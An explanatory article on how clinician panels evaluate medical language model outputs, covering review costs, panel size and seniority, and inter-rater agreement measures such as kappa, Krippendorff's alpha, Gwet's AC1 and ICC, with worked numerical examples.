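# Expert clinician review of medical language model outputs: its cost, and how panel size and reviewer seniority affect the strength of the evidence

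## What clinician panels judge and how they are usually made up

In expert clinician review, doctors, nurses or other health professionals read text that a language model has written for medical use and score its quality. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. In medicine, people use such programs to summarise patient records, answer patients' questions and propose diagnoses. Hospitals, developers and researchers often ask a few clinicians to review a sample of the text to find out whether it is good enough to act on. Clinicians' time is scarce and expensive, so the samples and panels tend to be small, and it matters how strong their scores are as evidence.

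### Why exam scores and word overlap do not settle the question

The most familiar cheaper alternative to clinician review is an exam. MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a set way of scoring them), consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and a computer can mark it in moments. Models now score nearly perfectly on licensing exams, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a better one. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats such scores as an early signal that captures factual recall more than usefulness in practice. The scores may also overstate what models know. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) added more than 15,000 questions to a benchmark and changed the structure of the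 questions in four ways, to remove the advantage a model can gain from guessing and from answer biases. It concluded that ordinary multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

A summary of a forty-page record also lacks an exam's list of possible answers, and McKinney and colleagues point out that free text may have no single correct version.

Older automatic measures compare the model's text with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both count shared words and word sequences. Suppose the reference reads "CT shows no evidence of pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung) and the model writes "CT shows evidence of pulmonary embolism". All six of the model's words appear in the seven-word reference, but the meaning is the opposite. Another model writes "The scan ruled out a clot in the lungs", which is correct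 but shares no words with the reference. *Understanding Large Language Models in Healthcare*, a 2025 guide for clinicians, reports very little correlation between automatic metrics and human judgment.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes two studies with opposite results. In one, general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools on benchmarks. In the other, physicians graded answers to real point-of-care questions in their own specialty, and a specialised tool came first. The studies used different questions as well as different graders, so the graders may not be the reason the results differed.

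Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the gap between how models perform on tests and how they perform in use. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and assigned most of them a model for help (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since superseded by newer models). When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the models' scores on matching MedQA questions were largely uncorrelated with people's results. Much of the failure arose because people left out symptoms or did not take up the model's suggestions. A clinician panel reading a model's answer to a complete, tidy question would have missed these problems.

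A clinician can notice that a summary has left out the word "no", that a dose is wrong for a patient with kidney failure, or that the one finding the next doctor needs is missing. Some teams now use a second language model to look for such errors, but its judgments need to be checked against those of clinicians.

### One review from start to finish

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical emergency department testing models for summarising clinical notes. The hospital samples 130 notes and recruits seven reviewers: four physicians of differing seniority, two nurses and a pharmacist. The reviewers receive two hours of training and score a trial batch of ten summaries alongside the original records. They then discuss where their scores differ, and the team clarifies the instructions. The main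 round takes two weeks.

To judge a summary, a reviewer generally starts by reading the patient's record, including the triage note, test results and drug list, and forms a view of what the next clinician would need to know. The reviewer then checks whether the record supports each statement in the summary, which catches errors and inventions, and whether the summary includes each important fact from the record, which catches omissions. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the summary points to them.

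The reviewer then scores the summary on a rubric, a set of written criteria. In the emergency department example, the criteria include accuracy and comprehensiveness. Reviewers also mark bias as present or absent and grade harm on a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. On a five-point rubric for accuracy, a summary might score 5 if it has no errors, 3 if it has an error that would not change treatment, and 1 if it has an error that could injure the patient.

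After the reviewers finish scoring, the study team checks how closely they agree. It settles disputed scores by discussion or by bringing in another reviewer, a step called adjudication, and then calculates the mean or median score for each criterion. A mean of 4.6 looks reassuring even if one summary in fifty leaves out an allergy, so the team should also report the number of harmful summaries.

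### The basic terms, in a small example

Suppose three clinicians each score the same four summaries for accuracy, from 1 to 5. Each summary is an output, each clinician is a reviewer, and the three clinicians together are the panel. A rating is one reviewer's score for one output on one criterion, so this study has twelve ratings. Statisticians call this design crossed because every reviewer scores every output.

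| Output | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Summary 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Summary 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Summary 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |

The overall mean is 3.83, but four other summaries would have produced a somewhat different mean. The standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value. Dividing the standard deviation of the four summary means (1.11) by the square root of the number of summaries (2) gives an estimated standard error of 0.55. So the average that these three clinicians would give to summaries of this kind in general could easily be half a point higher or lower.

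Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than differences between reviewers or chance. The three clinicians mostly agree about which summaries are good and which is poor, and a single reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.77 out of 1 on one of the several coefficients researchers use.

Validity is whether the scores measure what matters. Suppose Summary 1 omits a penicillin allergy that the record mentions only in a scanned letter, which none of the three reviewers opened. They would all wrongly give the summary high marks, and nothing in the table would reveal the error.

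Much of the medical literature uses "reliability" to mean whether people can trust a model's answers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), for example, lists accuracy, completeness and safety among the indicators of reliability.

### Precision, generality and validity

The strength of evidence from a clinician review has three parts, and a study can be strong in one and weak in another.

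Precision is the easiest to improve. If the panel in the example read 100 summaries as varied as those four, the standard error would fall from 0.55 to 0.11.

If the same three clinicians read all hundred summaries and happen to be lenient, the mean score will be too high, and having them read more summaries won't correct it. This limits the result's generality, which is how far it holds for other outputs and other clinicians. For example, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, put 50 questions from the German guideline on cancer of the mouth to six models three times each, which produced 900 outputs. Three reviewers scored every output, giving 2,700 ratings for each criterion. Those ratings are a lot of evidence about how these three clinicians judge answers to those 50 questions, but much less about other questions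 or how other clinicians would judge them.

A study can lack both precision and generality. In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills in Health Care*, from December 2025, four infectious disease experts scored the models, but their agreement was poor. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small or moderate differences between models. They also tested each model on a single case, so an apparent difference between models might reflect a difference between cases.

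Adding more outputs and reviewers does little for validity if the reviewers are the wrong people to judge the criterion. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians scored how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would be for patients. Even if twenty surgeons find an explanation of spinal fusion clear, that doesn't show that a patient would.

### Who sits on the panels

The best recent overview of actual practice is the same scoping review, a survey of existing research that doesn't grade its quality. Yang and colleagues found 71 studies in which people judged a model's medical answers. They classed 26 as clinical, meaning the model supported clinicians' decisions or paperwork, and 45 as public health, meaning mostly answers and education for patients and the public.

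| Panel | Clinical studies | Public health studies | All | With five or fewer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 19 | 32 | 51 | 37 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Clinicians and non-clinicians | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Non-clinicians only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Not clearly reported | 2 | 1 | 3 | unknown |
| Total | 26 | 45 | 71 | 47 |

Two thirds of the panels had five members or fewer, and 22 of the 71 had only one or two. On a panel of two, one unusually strict reviewer supplies half the evidence. Most panels drew on a single specialty, since a team of hand surgeons testing a model on hand surgery will ask other hand surgeons. Most studies therefore report one specialty's view of patients whom several kinds of clinician would normally treat.

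Panels scored accuracy in 56 of the 71 studies and completeness in 37. Only 18 studies scored safety in any form, and only 12 of those assessed whether an answer could do harm. The five-point scale was the most common format, and many teams wrote their own rubric. Few studies used established, validated instruments. Two relied on one alone, and another 14 combined two or more methods, in some cases adding a published scale such as the Global Quality Scale. Five studies did not define the criteria their reviewers scored. Where studies did give definitions, the same word could have different meanings, so Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity depending on the study.

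In these studies, the limitation researchers most often acknowledged was the subjectivity of their reviewers. In the clinical studies, the second most common was having too few reviewers. In the public health studies, researchers relatively often cited a narrow choice of reviewers and a lack of standard measures.

The review's account of the models is out of date, because its studies end in July 2025 and 70 of the 71 tested some version of ChatGPT, but its account of the panels is probably still current. Two later studies, though not a full survey, look much like the earlier ones. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, from August 2026, two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases scored 180 outputs. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, from October 2026, three paediatric rheumatologists reviewed ten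 cases of this childhood joint disease. The researchers say that the small numbers of reviewers and cases limit the study's statistical power and how far its findings generalise.

Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies from the period up to February 2024. Most used small panels, with no more than 20 reviewers, to judge 100 outputs or fewer, and studies with more reviewers tended to have fewer outputs. Panels were smallest for clinician decision support, where a mistake can reach a patient quickly, with a median of two reviewers. Tam and colleagues suggest that people qualified for that work are harder and more expensive to recruit. Blinding, which means hiding from reviewers whether a person or a model wrote the text, was reported in 41 of the 142 studies (29%), and 80 gave no information either way.

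It is often unclear how teams choose these numbers. McKinney and colleagues advise studies that compare systems to calculate beforehand how many cases they need to detect a clinically important difference. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs for decision support and for answering patients' questions, and 100 for other uses, with six reviewers for clinical applications and four for education or research. However, their output figures come from the 75th percentile of the studies in their own review, so a team that follows them will evaluate more outputs than most earlier studies did but won't know how precise its result will be. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, a Brazilian team that tested model-written prescription instructions in 2026 notes that there is no established consensus on sample size for this kind of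 validation with end users. The team set a target of at least 60 volunteers and ended up with 62.

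## Where the time and money go

A team can estimate what a clinician review will cost from a few quantities, most of which it knows or can guess before it starts:

Total cost = S + R × T + N × (m ÷ 60) × p + A

S is the set-up cost of writing the rubric, collecting or inventing the cases, and obtaining ethics and privacy approval. R is the number of reviewers the team recruits, and T is the cost of recruiting and training each one. N is the number of readings. A reading is one reviewer's assessment of one output, from opening the patient's record to entering the last score. Each reading takes m minutes, and reviewers earn p per hour. A is the cost of adjudication.

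The formula counts readings rather than ratings because a reviewer reads the record once and then scores every criterion. In a crossed design, N is the number of outputs times the number of reviewers, so five reviewers and 100 outputs require 500 readings.

Set-up costs about the same for three reviewers as for ten. Recruitment and training grow in proportion to the panel, and so does the number of readings in a crossed design, where every reviewer reads every output. If the team instead divides a fixed set of readings among more people, the total doesn't change. Adjudication can grow faster than the panel.

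### The hours behind one study of clinical summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) timed its reviewers. The researchers wanted to validate the PDSQI-9, a form for scoring summaries that language models write from patients' notes. It covers nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness. The imagined reader of each summary is a doctor who is about to see a patient for the first time and wants to know about the patient's earlier visits to other clinicians.

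The researchers drew 200 patients from the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics, each with notes from three to five earlier visits. The median length was 2,971 words for one patient's notes and about 330 words for a summary. GPT-4o wrote half the summaries, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B, wrote the rest. The researchers told the models to make mistakes in some summaries so that they could test the form on bad summaries as well as good ones.

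A good deal of work came before any scoring. Nine people, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, developed the form over three rounds, and three senior physicians tried it out until they agreed on its wording. The panel that then used the form was smaller, with seven members. The university's ethics board classed the study as exempt research. To protect patients' data, the team ran GPT-4o inside the health system's secure cloud and the other two models on local servers.

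The panel had five junior physicians, with one to five years of postgraduate experience, and two senior physicians with at least ten. Three other senior physicians scored three example cases for use in a live training session. The reviewers then had practice days to ask questions and raise disagreements. Finally, each reviewer scored three more cases alone, and the main round began once the team had confirmed that the reviewers agreed.

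The seven reviewers completed 779 readings of 200 summaries and answered 8,329 questions, or nearly 11 per reading. (The paper describes the readings as 779 summaries, but many summaries went to several reviewers.) Junior physicians took a median of 10.93 minutes per reading, including the time spent on the patient's notes, and the middle half of their readings took between 7.92 and 14.98 minutes. Senior physicians took a median of 9.82 minutes.

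The 779 readings would take 142 hours at the junior reviewers' pace and 127 hours at the senior physicians' pace. The true total should be closer to 142 hours, because the senior physicians read only a subset.

Both figures are probably too low, because they come from multiplying a median. A few very slow readings add more time than the quick ones save, which pulls the mean above the median. The juniors' times fit a log-normal distribution well (a common shape for data with a long tail of high values). Assuming that distribution, their mean was about 12.2 minutes and the total about 159 hours. A team that budgets from a median should add a margin for the slow readings, which in this case is 12%.

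The notes and summary together ran to about 3,300 words, so a reviewer who finished in 10.93 minutes would have had to read about 300 words a minute to cover everything, even if scoring took no time. That is fast for dense clinical notes, so some reviewers probably skimmed, which makes omissions easier to miss.

The length of the record therefore affects the cost more than the length of the summary does. The researchers cite a finding that one patient in five arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick*, some 206,000 words. At 300 words a minute, reading such a chart to check one summary would take more than 11 hours. Studies that ask doctors to judge a short answer to a short question avoid this expense, but they also leave out the patients for whom a summary would save the most time.

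### What an hour of a doctor's time costs

A hospital that uses its own doctors to review model outputs pays for their time. If a doctor's salary and benefits total $300,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work, each hour of review costs about $167. If the doctor cancels a clinic to score summaries, the hospital also loses that clinic's income.

A company without doctors on staff has to buy their spare time, often through a platform that supplies experts to AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, includes doctors among the specialists who sell their time this way. It gives advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, but none for doctors. A short EconoTimes news item, *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, puts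 the October 2026 average at Mercor, one of the larger platforms, at $110 an hour, with no separate figure for doctors. It also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

Advertised rates vary widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public listings, gives the median rate each platform advertises. On December 4, 2026, the medians for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Actual pay may differ, and because the medians pool three professions, they are a rough guide to rates in any one of them.

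| Hourly rate | Where it comes from | One reading of 10.93 minutes | 142 hours | 159 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | Lowest platform median for law, medicine and finance | $4 | $3,400 | $3,800 |
| $110 | Mercor average, all fields | $20 | $15,600 | $17,500 |
| $167 | Invented example of a salaried doctor | $30 | $23,700 | $26,500 |
| $300 | Highest platform median for law, medicine and finance | $55 | $42,600 | $47,600 |

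Scoring in the PDSQI-9 study would cost roughly $16,000 to $27,000 at the two middle rates. The choice of rate affects the estimate far more than the uncertainty about the hours does. These figures exclude the cost of training, any platform fee, and the time of the nine people who built the form.

The senior physicians took about 10% less time per reading, so a team could pay them about 11% more per hour and spend the same on each reading. A larger premium is worth paying only if their judgments are better.

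### What a larger panel adds to the bill

Tam and colleagues' hypothetical emergency department had 130 summaries, two hours of training and a trial batch of ten. Suppose every reviewer scores every summary, taking 10.93 minutes on each (the junior physicians' median), and everyone costs $110 an hour.

Estimating adjudication time also requires assumptions. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of giving a summary a score that the others dispute, and the whole panel discusses each disputed summary for five minutes. The chance that a summary is disputed is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three reviewers and 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, with seven.

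| | Three reviewers | Seven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Training and trial batch | 11.5 hours | 26.8 hours |
| Main round | 71.0 hours | 165.8 hours |
| Discussion of disputed summaries | 8.8 hours | 39.6 hours |
| Total before set-up | about 91 hours | about 232 hours |
| Cost at $110 an hour | about $10,000 | about $25,500 |

The larger panel has 2.3 times as many members but spends 4.5 times as much time on adjudication, because more summaries are in dispute and more people take part in each discussion. A team can reduce this time by sending disputed summaries to one extra reviewer, or by reporting the average score along with the disagreement. The PDSQI-9 reviewers did not need to reconcile their scores, because the purpose was to measure how closely they agreed.

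In the main round, each reviewer has nearly 24 hours of reading, regardless of panel size. The hypothetical hospital allows two weeks for it, or nearly 12 hours a week on top of clinical work. A real panel would probably take longer or lose reviewers.

### Reviewers who never start

With unpaid reviewers, p is zero, but the other terms remain. For *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Brazilian researchers sought volunteers among physicians, dentists and nurses with the right to prescribe. They emailed 1,111 invitations with the help of local health managers.

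| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,111 | 100% |
| Gave consent and received training | 134 | 12% |
| Completed at least some of the work | 62 | 6% |

Of the 134 people who consented, 72 didn't complete a single evaluation. The team sent 18 invitations for each working reviewer it found, and trained more than two people for each one it kept. The training included written and video explanations, online meetings and a permanent channel for questions.

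R in the formula therefore has to include everyone recruited. A team that needs 62 active reviewers and expects to keep 46% of those who sign up must plan to train about 134.

The 62 who remained produced 198 readings, about three each, whereas the seven PDSQI-9 reviewers averaged 111. If training had taken one hour per person in both studies, the Brazilian team would have spent 41 minutes on training per reading, and the PDSQI-9 team about half a minute. The Brazilian result is more general because its prescribers came from many municipalities, but when many reviewers each read only a few outputs, most of the extra time and money goes to recruitment and training.

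The dropouts also left two of the 48 tests with no reviewer and eight with only one. The researchers had created the tests by combining 16 clinical scenarios with three models, and the software assigned them to volunteers at random. A team that expects dropouts can have its software assign the least-reviewed tests first instead of choosing purely at random.

### When most of the effort goes into set-up

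Public test questions may have found their way into a model's training data, in which case a good score may only show that the model has seen the answers. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, avoided this by having doctors write 500 new cases. At least two other physicians checked each one for accuracy, clarity and fit to its task, and the group revised it until all the reviewers agreed. That makes 500 drafts and at least 1,000 checks before a model had answered anything. If a check took ten minutes, the checks alone would come to 167 hours, more than the median-based estimate for all the scoring in the PDSQI-9 study. (Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which made two of the three models they compared, so their choice of cases deserves a closer look than usual.)

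If a study uses real patient records, doctors don't have to write test cases, but the study needs privacy approval and secure computing. Whether using records is cheaper than writing cases depends on what the hospital already has in place.

OpenAI spent much more on set-up for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should contain or avoid. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark of similar design, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

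If writing and checking one criterion took three minutes, the set would have required about 2,400 hours, or nine hours from each physician, and $267,000 at $110 an hour. S becomes very large, but because a language model then applies the criteria to each new reply, the physicians' part of N × (m ÷ 60) × p falls almost to zero for each further model tested. This is worthwhile for a company that tests many models, but not for a hospital that wants to check one tool once.

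HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, covers tasks that clinicians themselves bring to a chatbot, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that physicians wrote the conversations and adjudicated them in several stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately trying to expose the models' weaknesses. In a separate check of citations, three doctors independently specified the correct sources for each of 355 examples, so this one narrow question required 1,065 pieces of expert work.

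OpenAI also had physicians write their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, as a baseline for the models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a similar exercise, in which a separate panel of physicians compared the doctors' replies with the models' across 3,500 responses. This kind of baseline needs one group of doctors to write the replies and another to judge them.

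The Decoder reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company in total. Even at only two minutes each, the reviews would take 23,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $2.6 million. Hardly any hospital or university group could carry out review on that scale.

### Models that change before the review is finished

The average PDSQI-9 reviewer had about 20 hours of reading, which would take ten weeks for a doctor who can spare two hours a week. Adding reviewers doesn't shorten this time in a crossed design, because each one has to read everything. Rubric writing, approval and recruitment come before the reading, and analysis and publication come after it.

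Models can be replaced before clinicians finish reviewing them. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant, which did substantially better on OpenAI's health evaluations, in May. A ten-week scoring round that began with the first model could easily have ended after the second came out. Kocaman and colleagues published results on GPT-4o in December 2025, and the Brazilian team published results on ChatGPT-4.0 and Llama 3.1 in May 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) compared 22 model releases on medical tasks in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but none of the models from those two studies.

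Sometimes a review's conclusion becomes outdated when newer models replace the ones tested. In the HealthBench work, doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models, but The Decoder reports that they could no longer do so for the April 2025 models. A hospital that relied on the earlier result would have kept paying doctors for edits that no longer improved the answers.

The benchmarks also become less useful over time. About a year and a half after HealthBench was released, the InclusionMed team tested eight current models on it and found that the scores no longer distinguished them well.

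How useful a study remains after its model is replaced depends on what it tested. A finding that GPT-4o's summaries are accurate enough for a clinic has little value once the clinic has moved to another model. The PDSQI-9 researchers tested a scoring form, which another team can use on a newer model's summaries, though it should check that reviewers still agree when the errors are rarer and subtler.

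A team can also keep its results more current by writing the rubric, obtaining approval and training the reviewers on an older model's outputs first, then generating the outputs for the main round only when the panel is ready to start. The results will then be out of date only by the time scoring and publication take.

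## How agreement between reviewers is measured

When several reviewers have scored the same outputs, a team can measure how closely they agree. The more closely they agree, the better one clinician's score predicts the score a similar clinician would give. Researchers can choose from several coefficients to measure agreement. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark write that agreement in a single dataset can be rated anywhere from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient, and they warn that researchers could simply pick the most flattering one.

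### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two reviewers who accepted or rejected summaries by tossing a coin would agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when reviewers agree about as often as chance would predict. A negative value means they agree less often than that.

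Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers who use unordered categories, such as "correct" and "incorrect". Fleiss' kappa is used for larger panels. It averages agreement over all pairs of reviewers and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole panel uses each category.

On a five-point scale, both versions treat scores of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close. In the earlier example of four summaries, Reviewer A gave scores of 5, 4, 2 and 5, and Reviewer B gave 4, 4, 3 and 5. They matched on two summaries and were one point apart on the other two. Plain kappa is 0.33. Weighted kappa is 0.56 if the penalty grows in proportion to the gap and 0.75 if it grows with the square of the gap. *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* calls such weights arbitrary. Readers can't interpret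 a weighted kappa if the paper doesn't report its weights.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, with categories or numerical scores, and with missing ratings, so it is useful when reviewers skip outputs or see only some of them.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used alpha to measure how much ten physicians agreed on the difficulty of 200 German exam-style questions. Each physician rated every question as easy, medium or hard, and also judged five models' answers to it. The researchers coded the difficulty ratings as 0, 1 and 2 and squared the differences, so a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as one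 between "easy" and "medium". Alpha was only 0.208, so the physicians agreed little about which questions were hard, though they agreed much more about which answers were correct.

### When reviewers accept almost everything

Suppose two reviewers each decide whether 100 summaries are safe to use. They both accept 90, and each accepts five that the other rejects. They then read 100 summaries from a much worse model. This time they both accept 45 and both reject 45, and each again accepts five that the other rejects.

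| | Good model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 45 |
| Both reject | 0 | 45 |
| Only A accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only B accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With the good model, each reviewer accepts 95 summaries out of 100. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the 0.90 observed, and kappa is −0.05. With the worse model, each reviewer accepts half the summaries, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80, even though the reviewers disagree just as often. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem. It arises when one verdict is far more common than the other.

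Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs that the reviewers accept. The estimate is 0.50 when they accept half and falls towards zero as they accept nearly all or nearly none. For the good model it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives an AC1 of 0.89. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) argue for AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, using the ratings that three evaluators gave to 57 clinical trials.

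However, an AC1 of 0.89 doesn't show that the two reviewers never reject the same summary, which is important in a safety review. Each rejects five summaries that seem unsafe, and the other accepts all five. A kappa near zero fairly describes how well this panel can catch unsafe summaries. AC1 is the better measure if the hospital only wants to know what share of summaries clinicians would accept, since both reviewers accept 95%. Publishing the four counts helps because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from them.

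Philipp and colleagues found the same effect with real physicians. For each model's answers, they averaged agreement over all 45 pairs of physicians.

| Model whose answers the physicians judged | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.1% (86.3–91.7) | 0.618 (0.514–0.711) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9% (79.9–85.7) | 0.656 (0.595–0.713) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Physicians agreed more often about the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, yet its kappa is lower. Only 13.6% of its answers were correct, so a physician who marked nearly every answer incorrect would usually agree with the others. The larger model got about 43% right across the full set of 3,800 questions. The published averages imply that chance agreement was roughly 71% for the smaller model's answers and 50% for the larger one's. Correcting for chance removes the smaller model's clear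 lead of six percentage points in raw agreement, but the two kappas are too close, given their intervals, to show that physicians agreed less about its answers.

Philipp and colleagues also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which is twice the percent agreement minus 1. It avoids the paradox by assuming that chance agreement is always 50%, so it gives no information beyond the percent agreement.

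### Reliability as a share of variation

For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is a ratio of variances:

ICC = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + error variance)

In the earlier example, three clinicians scored four summaries. Differences between the summaries contribute an estimated variance of 1.11, and disagreement between the clinicians contributes 0.33. The ICC is 1.11 ÷ 1.44, or 0.77.

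Forms of ICC differ partly in whether they count a reviewer's overall strictness as error. Suppose Reviewer C had scored every summary one point lower. The "consistency" ICC would stay at 0.77, because C's scores would still rise and fall with the others'. The "absolute agreement" ICC would drop to 0.53, because it counts the one-point shift as error. A team that uses a score of 4 as a pass mark needs the absolute agreement version, since a strict reviewer will fail outputs that a lenient one passes.

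Researchers also choose whether to treat reviewers as representing a wider group of similar clinicians ("random") or as the only reviewers of interest ("fixed"), a distinction Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. A result for fixed reviewers doesn't extend to anyone else. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat reviewers as fixed. Their view fits most clinical studies, because a hospital that applies a published result will use its own doctors as reviewers.

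| Coefficient | Reviewers | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Categories |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories, such as a five-point scale |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Unordered categories, with the same number of ratings for each output |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories or numerical scores, including incomplete data |
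| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered categories, especially when one is much more common (a version called AC2 handles ordered and numerical scores) |
| ICC | Two or more | Numerical scores, and sometimes yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0 |

### One reviewer or the average of a panel

An ICC can describe how reliable one reviewer's score is or how reliable the average of the whole panel is. The average is more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two:

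R_k = k r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer's score and R_k is the reliability of the average of k reviewers' scores. For the three clinicians, r is 0.77 and R_3 is 3 × 0.77 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 0.91. Both figures come from the same ratings, but 0.91 looks much better because it describes the average rather than a single reviewer. The formula assumes that the reviewers are about equally good and make their errors independently.

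It also works in reverse, which lets a reader find the single-reviewer figure behind a published average:

r = R_k ÷ (k − (k − 1) R_k)

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports an ICC of 0.867 for the PDSQI-9, its form for scoring summaries of patients' notes. That figure is for the average of five reviewers' scores. The implied ICC for a single reviewer is 0.867 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.867), or about 0.57, which is close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 that the paper also reports for the form. Most of the gap between the two reported coefficients therefore comes from averaging.

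Reviewers agreed less on the form's "Accurate" criterion, which is probably the one a hospital cares about most. Its ICC is 0.791 for the average of five reviewers, which implies about 0.43 for one reviewer, and its alpha is 0.394. By the single-reviewer ICC, more than half of the variation in one physician's accuracy scores comes from something other than differences between the summaries.

The gap between the reliability of a panel's average and that of a single clinician grows with the size of the panel. In Deschepper's Belgian study, *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians answered 94 yes/no questions about each of 30 summaries of hospital discharge letters. The ICC for these questions was 0.945, but the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36. Deschepper attributes the contrast partly to the prevalence problem, since 88%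 of the answers to questions about layout were "yes", but panel size alone could explain it. If 0.945 is the ICC for the average of all 31 clinicians, as its size suggests, the ICC for one clinician is 0.36, the same as the median kappa.

| Score | Reviewers | Reported ICC | Implied ICC for one reviewer | Other coefficient reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDSQI-9, whole form | 5 | 0.867 | 0.57 | Alpha 0.575 |
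| PDSQI-9, "Accurate" | 5 | 0.791 | 0.43 | Alpha 0.394 |
| Belgian letters, all yes/no questions | 31 | 0.945 | 0.36 | Median kappa 0.36 |
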